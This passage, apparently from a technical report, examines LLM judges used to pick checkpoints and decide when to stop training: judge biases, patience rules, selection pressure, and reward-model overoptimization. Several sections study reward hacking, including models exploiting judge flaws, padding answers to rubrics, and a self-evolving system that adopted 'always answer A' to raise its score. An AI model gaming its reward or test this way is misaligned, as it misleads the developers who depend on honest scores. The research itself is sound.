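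Stronger judges can show such effects too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, were highly susceptible to several. Li, Lou and colleagues used that reward model to train their Qwen models, and a model can learn during training to exploit whatever its reward model overrates.

### The order of the answers

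Order bias varies widely between judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so a high rate can come from indecision as well as from a preference for one position.

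The direction of the contradictions helps separate these explanations. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's results on a set of summaries, and in 87% of them the judge chose the answer shown second both times. Order affected only 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results, and those were split much more evenly between the first and second positions.

The newest large judges seem to have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found none in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. Size or cost may matter too. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means always choosing the same position. Soumik found almost no position bias in either model, but that test used two identical answers and allowed a tie, so a judge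 could easily avoid choosing.

Order bias can differ between checkpoints if the checkpoint's answer always comes before the baseline's. Suppose the judge chooses the first answer whenever it rates the two about equally good. If this happens on 10% of an early checkpoint's prompts, and those prompts should count as ties, the checkpoint gains 5 undeserved points. A later checkpoint closer in quality to the baseline might have such close calls on 30% of prompts and gain 15. This drift is an inference, although *DIAL* (2026) notes earlier evidence that sensitivity to order depends on how difficult the comparison is.

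Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage, because each answer gets the favored position once. It does not recover the information the judge lost by attending to position. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 53% of prompts and a checkpoint wins 55% of the rest. Counting the contradictions as ties gives

0.47 × 55% + 0.53 × 50% = 52.4%

The lead shrinks from 5 points to 2.4, so the developer needs more prompts to detect it. *OSCAR* (2026) makes the related point that statistical models of judges that leave out position can underestimate how sensitive a judge with a strong position bias is to quality.

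Swapping also doesn't correct for length or formatting bias, because an answer's length and formatting are the same in either position. Even for order bias, the benefit depends on the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied pointwise judges, which can favor a score because of where it appears in the list of options. Balancing the order of the options clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the most biased judges. The other four results were inconclusive.

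### Preference for the judge's own model

Judges may also favor answers from the model they are built on. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge five models, including themselves. These are the win rates that two of the models received against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 points |
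| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 points |

Claude's lead over Mistral was largest when Claude was the judge and smallest when Mistral was, which is consistent with self-preference. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. Gera and colleagues also found some self-preference, but it was not consistent across the different ways they asked judges for a verdict.

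A 13-point change in the difference between two models would be more than enough to reverse the order of neighbouring checkpoints. But self-preference usually affects checkpoints from one run about equally. If a Qwen judge favors answers from Qwen models, it probably favors every checkpoint of a Qwen model by a similar amount, so their order doesn't change. Self-preference is more likely to change the ranking when a developer compares checkpoints from different base models, or when training makes a model more like the judge.

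A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better, in which case even a perfect judge would prefer them. Likewise, a small model that learns to imitate a better one should score higher, even when the better model is the judge. Suppose a checkpoint trained on answers from a judge's family gets a win rate of 64% from that judge and 55% from another company's judge. If people would give it 63%, the unrelated judge has the larger bias. Telling which judge is wrong requires human verdicts or true labels, not just a disagreement between judges.

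### Preference leakage

In *Instruct-SkillMix*, the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, so it might have favored a style the new model had learned from those answers. Li, Sun and colleagues call this kind of bias "preference leakage". It is harder to notice than ordinary self-preference because the judge and the new model can come from different companies.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They then compared these copies, or students, in pairs, with the models that had written their training data as judges. The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. For each student, it is

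(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from the two teachers) / average win rate from the two teachers

and the final score is the average for the two students. If two students are equally good but each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher, when judging, gives its own student a win rate of about 62%. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs. One possible reason for the low GPT-4o and Llama scores is that the two models write so similarly that each favors the other's student as much as its own. If so, using a judge from another company does not always avoid this bias.

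For GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students, leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Judge's relationship to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Style explains a good part of the effect. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked, so the bias does not seem to depend on recognition. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger for writing, where developers most need a judge.

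Li, Sun and colleagues measured leakage only in students that had finished training. They found that it rose with the share of training data that came from the judge's relative, with no safe threshold. This suggests that a student also becomes more like its teacher as training continues, which would give later checkpoints an unfair advantage. But a student may learn its teacher's style early and then keep it, in which case leakage would distort a comparison between the first and tenth epochs but have little effect on one between the ninth and tenth.

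Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning but 5.2% after direct preference optimization, in which the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers. It was −2.7% when the students had no training and just saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt.

The leakage score does not use human verdicts, so it cannot rule out that each teacher has good reasons for preferring its student. A smaller test with human verdicts suggests that at least some of the preference is unjustified. When one of two answers came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, GPT-4's errors in favor of that model were 17.8 percentage points more common than its errors in favor of the other. Traits such as length may account for some of this difference, but it cannot simply reflect better answers from the related model, because an error in that model's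 favor means that people preferred the other answer.

### Search rankings built from human labels

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a 2025 study of search engines, compared programs that used language models to sort search results with rankings built directly from human labels. The human-label rankings put the passages that people had marked as most relevant first. The study also made deliberately worse versions of these rankings by swapping some of the best passages with some of the worst.

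Both people's labels and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels then scored every ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. These are some of the results for the 2019 set of queries:

| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.673 | 0.881 | +0.208 |
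| Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Human labels, best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |
| Human labels, unchanged | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

Under the human labels, the unchanged ranking, which was built from those labels, scored far above every language-model ranker. Gemini scored it below even the weakest of them. Gemini's bias was about 0.2 for the language-model rankers and slightly negative for the unchanged ranking. This difference was large enough to reverse a true gap of 0.145 between the unchanged ranking and the Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker.

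This comparison is not entirely fair to the judge. People's labels were used both to build the human-label ranking and to score it, so any mistakes in those labels counted in its favor. The language-model rankers may have had a similar advantage with a language-model judge. The result shows that judges can favor systems whose decisions resemble their own, but it probably overstates how wrong Gemini was.

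All the rankers sorted the same existing passages, so the bias did not come from a preference for AI-written prose. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did not rate passages rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash as more relevant than the originals.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better at comparing similar systems. Kendall's tau between its order and the human order was only 0.08 for the 2019 queries and 0.14 for the 2020 queries across all 14 systems, but 0.60 and 0.87 among the six rankings built from human labels. Checkpoints from one run are also similar to each other, so a judge may order them reasonably well even if it would badly misjudge how they compare with a different kind of model.

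## Stopping training on a judge's score

A developer who uses the judge to decide whether to keep training sees only the scores so far, not the whole series available when choosing among finished checkpoints. A fall in the score might be the start of a decline or just a bad reading. Stopping too late wastes computing time but leaves the best checkpoint on disk, whereas stopping too early means it is never produced.

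*Autorubric* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which researchers scored the model's answers to 81 validation prompts against a rubric after every five steps. The average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The researchers did not stop the run early. They let it continue to step 49, then chose the checkpoint from step 25. A rule that stopped after two evaluations without a new best score would have ended the run by step 35, but might have ended it before step 25.

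### Patience rules

Such rules are called patience rules. The developer sets how often to evaluate, the smallest improvement that counts (the margin), and how many evaluations to wait for one (the patience). The rule then works as follows:

1. Record the first checkpoint's score as the best score and set a counter to zero.
2. At each later evaluation, check whether the new score beats the best score by at least the margin. If it does, make it the new best score and reset the counter to zero. If not, add one to the counter.
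3. When the counter reaches the patience, stop training and keep the checkpoint that set the best score.

Here is an invented run in which the true win rate peaks at evaluation 6. The judge has no bias, and its random errors are about what 1,000 prompts would give:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate (%) | 44 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
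| Judge's score (%) | 45 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 55 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 47 |

With a margin of 1 point and a patience of 2, the rule stops training at evaluation 4, while the model is still improving. The best score so far is 49, at evaluation 2, and the next two scores, 48 and 49, don't beat it. The developer keeps checkpoint 2, which is 7 points worse than the peak.

With a patience of 4, training continues past that dip. A lucky score of 55 at evaluation 8 then resets the counter, so training runs until evaluation 12, twice as long as necessary. Because of selection optimism, the developer keeps checkpoint 8, which is 2 points worse than checkpoint 6.

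Raising the margin to 3 points helps here, because the rule then ignores the 55, stops at evaluation 9 and keeps checkpoint 5, only a point below the peak. But a 3-point margin would also stop a run that improved steadily by half a point per evaluation, since four evaluations would add only 2 points.

Small differences in the wording of a stopping rule can change when training ends. *Log Statements Generation via Deep Learning* (2023) evaluated its models every 10,000 steps and stopped training when the score had risen by less than 0.01 over five evaluations. This rule compares the current score with the one from five evaluations earlier, so a single low score can end a run even if the previous score was the highest so far.

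Waiting longer before stopping usually improves the result slightly but takes much more training time. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs of small neural networks in the 1990s, using error on examples with known answers. Slower rules reduced the final error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. The fastest rules matched the best result of any rule in about 60% of runs, and the slowest did so in about 80%. In one run, the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began.

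Some developers have used much less patience with judges. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers. The training rewards came from the model itself and the final scores from GPT-4, so a separate judge controlled stopping. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* used a similar procedure with GPT-4-Turbo and stopped when the average win rate fell. Part of that average came from comparisons with the previous checkpoint, so a fall is hard to interpret. If checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 on 60% of prompts and checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 on 55%, the win rate has fallen even though the model has improved twice. A win rate near 50% on 253 prompts also has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone could easily trigger the stopping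 rule.

A developer can test several stopping rules on one pilot run by training to the end, saving the scores, and working out where each rule would have stopped. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) did this with repeated drafts of an answer. It generated each series of drafts once and judged each distinct draft at most once, so the rules differed only in where they stopped. Checkpoints also require a moderate amount of judging. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers to 100 prompts at twelve points in each run, or 1,200 answers per run.

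### When the judge's bias grows during training

A stopping rule can use uncalibrated scores as long as they rank the checkpoints in the right order, and a constant bias does not change that order. If the judge halved every difference between scores, the developer would have to halve the rule's margin, but the same checkpoint would still score highest.

That order no longer holds if the judge's bias grows during training. Suppose the judge rewards length and the answers keep getting longer, so that it overrates each checkpoint by 2 points more than the one before. Without random errors, its scores from evaluation 6 onwards would be 66, 67, 68, 68, 69, 70 and 71, while the true win rate fell from 54% to 47%. None of the three rules above would stop the run. In general, the score keeps rising as long as the bias grows faster than quality falls.

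*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge to supply the training reward and to score held-out prompts, and both scores rose throughout the run. The researchers reasonably argue that the gains extended beyond the training prompts. But growing bias in the judge's scores would also make both rise, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet compared the judge with people or another judge.

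### Crop scientists and judges on rice-growing advice

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can find the peak across successive versions of a text. Experts also scored the versions. No model's weights changed, so the study is only indirect evidence about training.

The study began with a statistical model of rice yields in 28 fields on a Japanese farm. In Round 0, Claude Sonnet 4 received a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model's predictions and wrote advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, it proposed new analyses, wrote the code for them, received the results and rewrote the advice. For example, the advice in Round 0 recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the advice in Round 3 gave water depths in centimetres and the temperatures at which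 to act.

Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. They saw the versions in random order and did not know which round each came from. These are the average scores:

| | Round 0 | Peak | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |

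The judges were too generous by 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the criterion, but they mostly ranked the rounds as the experts did, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared the rounds in which the scores peaked, for each of the seven criteria and for the overall average. The judges' average score peaked within one round of the experts' peak in all eight comparisons.

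Individual judges varied widely. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the experts' peak on seven of the eight series (87.5%). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst. It did so on only one series (12.5%), fewer than the two or so expected from random guessing. Self-preference may explain its poor result, but one judge and eight overlapping series can't establish the cause.

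The judges' bias also grew. On average, they overrated Round 0 by 1.1 points and Round 10 by 2.5, so they preferred the last version to the first, while the experts thought it was much worse. The peak was still visible in the judges' scores because the experts' scores fell by 2.3 points after Round 3. A one-point decline might not have shown up.

The best time to stop also depended on the criterion. Scores for conciseness were highest in the early rounds. Scores for the treatment of costs kept rising until Rounds 7 and 8 among the experts and Round 9 among the judges. The farm data contained no economic information, so both groups were rewarding unsupported cost advice. A rubric that gave costs more weight would have favored a later stop, even with human raters.

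Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend testing several judges against a small set of expert ratings, excluding any related to the model that writes the text, and stopping training when the remaining judges' best score no longer improves. They describe this as guidance from one case study. They located the peaks after all 11 rounds were complete, so they did not test how well a stopping rule applied during training would have worked.

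### RecurSE: accuracy rose while the reward got worse

In *RECURSE* (August 2026), Liu, Zhuang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that decides whether an answer meets each rule in a rubric. A copy of the same model, updated at every step, checked the judge's reasoning and scored it from 0 to 4. That score was the only reward.

Every ten steps, the researchers tested the judge and the checker on 100 prompts with human-verified labels, which they did not use in the reward. The obvious stopping signal was the judge's accuracy on these prompts. Their alternative also counted the checker's errors:

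signal = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error divided by 4, the length of its scale. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and both can be wrong. The two signals disagreed late in the run:

| | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error (0–4 scale) | 1.03 | 1.32 |
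| Combined signal | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Accuracy on the validation prompts peaked at step 180, while the combined signal peaked at step 130. Liu and colleagues then compared the checkpoints on four other tests, covering medical answers, choices between two answers, summaries and professional tasks. Step 180 scored an average of 5.41 points below each test's best checkpoint, compared with 1.20 points for step 130. The last checkpoint averaged 5.51 points below the best, so choosing by accuracy was hardly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

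These averages mix different units, because the summary test is scored as a correlation, which Liu and colleagues appear to have multiplied by 100. That correlation fell from 0.441 at step 130 to 0.345 at step 200, and the drop accounts for more than half of the difference between the two checkpoints' averages. The judge's accuracy on the medical test also fell, from 85.9% to 82.9%.

By the end of the run, the checker had become too lenient and often gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4. A rising reward conceals this kind of growing bias, which the researchers could detect because they had human-verified labels. With a Gemma model, however, selecting by accuracy and by the combined signal gave the same checkpoint, step 160, so the combined signal did better in only one of the two runs. Both runs continued to step 200, and the researchers compared the selected checkpoints afterwards.

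### Stopping systems that revise their own instructions

Patience rules reduce each evaluation to one number, which discards information in the individual results. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, October 2026) proposes a stopping test that uses those individual results, for systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or a document of instructions. In each round, the system writes a new version, runs it and the current version on the same validation tasks, and keeps whichever gets more of them right.

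For each task, let X be +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the current version is right, and 0 otherwise. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence that worthwhile improvement has ended. It starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X)

where ε is the smallest average gain worth another round, set at 0.01, and λ is a weight between 0 and 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a task that the new version gets right and the current one gets wrong roughly halves the evidence. The reverse result raises it by about 50%, and no change raises it by 0.5%. If a new version changes nothing on 200 tasks, the evidence grows by a factor of about 2.7. After three such rounds it is 19.9, just short of the 20 needed to stop.

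The test starts a new count in every round, so large early gains do not delay a later stop. When any count reaches 20, the system stops. It estimates that worthwhile improvement ended in the round where the largest count started, and returns the version from just before that round rather than the latest one.

Yin and colleagues compared this with running the full number of rounds. In the main experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the underlying model:

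| Benchmark | Stopped at | Tokens saved | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | Round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | Round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

None of the accuracy differences was statistically clear, but the interval for OfficeQA ran from −8.7 to +6.4 points, so a substantial loss is possible. On a spreadsheet benchmark where validation accuracy kept improving, from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, the test correctly never stopped the run. On a maths benchmark, the test stopped the run at round 8. In round 16 of the full run, the system accepted instructions to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised its score because "A" was so often the right option. The test had stopped earlier because the gains had ended, not because it had detected this trick.

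The statistical guarantee is only that, if worthwhile improvement never ends, the average wait before a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, which is half of a 40-round run.

A developer could try the same test on checkpoints by counting a judge's wins, ties and losses against the previous checkpoint as +1, 0 and −1. But Yin and colleagues used only tasks with right answers, and a judge's growing bias would make the test fail, as it does a patience rule. Suppose each new checkpoint is no better than the last, but the bias turns five of 200 ties into wins. With λ at 0.5, the evidence for stopping would grow 2.7 times each round without the bias. With the bias, it would shrink to about 9% of its previous value each round, and training would continue.

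## Overfitting to the judge

Developers talk about overfitting to a judge whenever its score rises more than the model's quality does. This can happen in three ways, and they need different remedies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + judge bias + noise

When a developer compares 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts, the winner probably had some luck on those prompts. This effect, called selection optimism, comes from noise in the scores.

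Part of the winning checkpoint's score may also come from differential bias. If the judge overrates bullet points, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to favor one that uses many of them, even if the judge had no influence on training.

The bias can grow if the judge also supplies the reward during training. Answers with bullet points then get higher rewards, so each update makes such answers more common, and the model may learn to add bullet points where they make the answer worse.

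Here is an invented example of each case, in which a typical checkpoint has a true win rate of 50%:

| Why the score is high | Judge, selection prompts | Same judge, new prompts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on the selection prompts | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| The checkpoint happens to suit the judge's errors | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| Training has reinforced the judge's errors | 65% | 65% | 47% |

New prompts expose only the luck.

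In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to rewrite the instructions of an AI research assistant and language-model judges to score its citations. On the 24 tasks used for selection, the best of seven versions scored 0.202 higher than the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 new tasks about other topics, it scored only 0.079 higher.

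Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing on few tasks with a noisy judge, rather than to memorization. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of memorized answers to training questions, but these answers added almost nothing, since the gain was only 0.090 even on those exact questions.

### How much pressure one choice applies

Researchers measure selection pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outcomes before and after selection. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the outcomes that selection produces, and its unit is the nat. Keeping only the better half of all candidates doubles the probability of each one kept, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

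For the best of K independent candidates, the divergence is at most

ln K − (K − 1)/K

To see why, let u be the share of possible candidates that score lower than a given one. That candidate wins only if the other K − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by K × u^(K−1). Among winners, ln u averages −1/K, so the logarithm of this factor averages ln K − (K − 1)/K. Ties make the choice partly random, which can only lower this average.

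| Independent candidates | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats |
| 20 | 2.0 nats |
| 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

A developer who chooses among 20 checkpoints is at most 20 times as likely to select any given type of checkpoint as one who picks at random. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 gets a high score by exploiting a rare flaw in the judge. About 2% of sets of 20 contain such a checkpoint, so the developer will choose one at most about 2% of the time. The limit of 20 holds even when the checkpoints resemble each other, although the formula assumes they are independent.

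This does not protect against common flaws. If 30% of independent checkpoints write padded answers that the judge overrates, a set of 20 will almost certainly contain at least one such checkpoint.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a related limit on the benefit. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a shift of D nats can raise it by at most σ × √(2D) on average. For 20 candidates, this is about 2σ. If the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, selecting with even a perfect judge can raise the win rate by at most about 2 points on average.

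The same inequality applies to the judge's bias if the bias also follows a bell curve. Choosing among 20 checkpoints can then inflate the chosen checkpoint's score by at most about two standard deviations of the bias. That is 1 point if the standard deviation across checkpoints is half a point, but 10 points if the model's style changed a lot during the run and the standard deviation is 5 points.

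### Repeated sweeps and training

The limits add up when a developer selects repeatedly. If a developer trains 20 models with different settings, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and starts the next 20 from it, five such sweeps can apply up to 5 × 2.05 = 10.2 nats, as much as a single choice among about 75,000 independent candidates. The limit for training 100 independent models and choosing once is 3.6 nats. Each later sweep also starts from a model that may already benefit from the judge's errors, so the undeserved credit can accumulate.

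Training against the judge can overfit to it much more than choosing a checkpoint can. Choosing can only find a flaw that some checkpoint already has, while training can make a rare behavior slightly more common, generate new answers from the changed model, and reward the behavior again, thousands of times. Choosing would require about 10²² independent candidates to apply 50 nats of optimization pressure.

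KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than selection did for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting its quality or its score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly affect both.

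### The 2022 curves for proxy and true reward

In a classic study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model is optimized against an imperfect scorer. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts.

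They optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward rose, peaked and then fell as the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

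α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization later lowers it. With best-of-n and invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

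Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger models gained less from being optimized against a proxy, but over-optimized by about the same amount.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. The expected gain in true reward is smaller than the gain in score, by the same shrinkage factor that applies to noisy checkpoint scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the true reward fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

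This is a reason to worry less about overfitting when choosing among ordinary checkpoints than when training against a judge. Best-of-n also applies more selection pressure than checkpoint selection with the same number of candidates, because it chooses separately for every prompt.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It used GPT-4's win rates as the true reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They found that the achievable gain depends on both the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Roughly, a developer has to square the number of comparisons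 to make twice as much divergence useful.

### Training against a language-model judge

Recent experiments show the same rise and fall when a language model scoring with a rubric provides the training reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, also scored the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

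On medical questions, the Claude judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o-mini judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the Claude judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias cannot make the two scores diverge like this. A bias that changes with the model's style could, and it could be in either judge. The researchers therefore also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like. This suggests that the bias was in the training judge.

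Their remedy was to leave out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, this raised Claude's score on the science questions from 50.4% to about 57%. But the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored 67.5%, compared with 69.4% and 69.8% for the runs with the remedy. In this case, stopping at the right time mattered much more than changing the reward, although the highest of 30 noisy scores somewhat overstates the true performance.

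The training judge's score could not have shown the developer when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training judges with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so selecting by that score would have been almost the same as keeping the last one. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score peaked much earlier.

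The quality of the training judge made a large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit since the previous check, and counted how many of these the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training, medical | Newly credited criteria the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
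| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

They also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. At each check, they put the rubric into the model's prompt, generated answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to follow the criteria unprompted. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The signal is promising, but it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out.

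### When the rubric itself is the problem

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the medical rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, choosing it on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

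*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Training raised a Qwen3-4B model's score on the usual kind of medical rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care. A language model applied all the criteria, so even the scores on the physicians' criteria don't directly measure what physicians would prefer.

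Length alone didn't explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged. The researchers blame how the rubric added up points, which let a model make up for a missed emergency with easy extras. They demonstrated this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Mentioning a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed it by about 1 point. A developer can easily run this kind of test before using a judge for training or selection.

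Training against a judge does not always make a model worse. In the same study, two judges without a rubric compared the trained and untrained models in four areas:

| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges strongly preferred the trained model for writing, and both leaned towards it for dialogue. They disagreed almost completely about science, so a developer who used only one judge would have been confident of the answer, whichever judge it was.

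*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found improvements that other judges confirmed. In every comparison, adding an expert-based rubric to the training reward raised the scores given by two outside judges that did not see the rubric, but only by about one point on a 100-point scale.

### Choosing with a test or training against it

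AI safety researchers have debated a simple argument that it is much safer to use an imperfect test to choose between finished models than to train a model to pass it. The argument has four premises:

1. Only 10% of the candidates that a training process produces are good.
2. The test passes 90% of good candidates and fails 90% of bad ones.
3. A small change to its weights is enough to make a bad candidate pass without making it good.
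4. Each new candidate is independent of the earlier ones and of their test results.

Suppose a developer keeps producing candidates until one passes. Out of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

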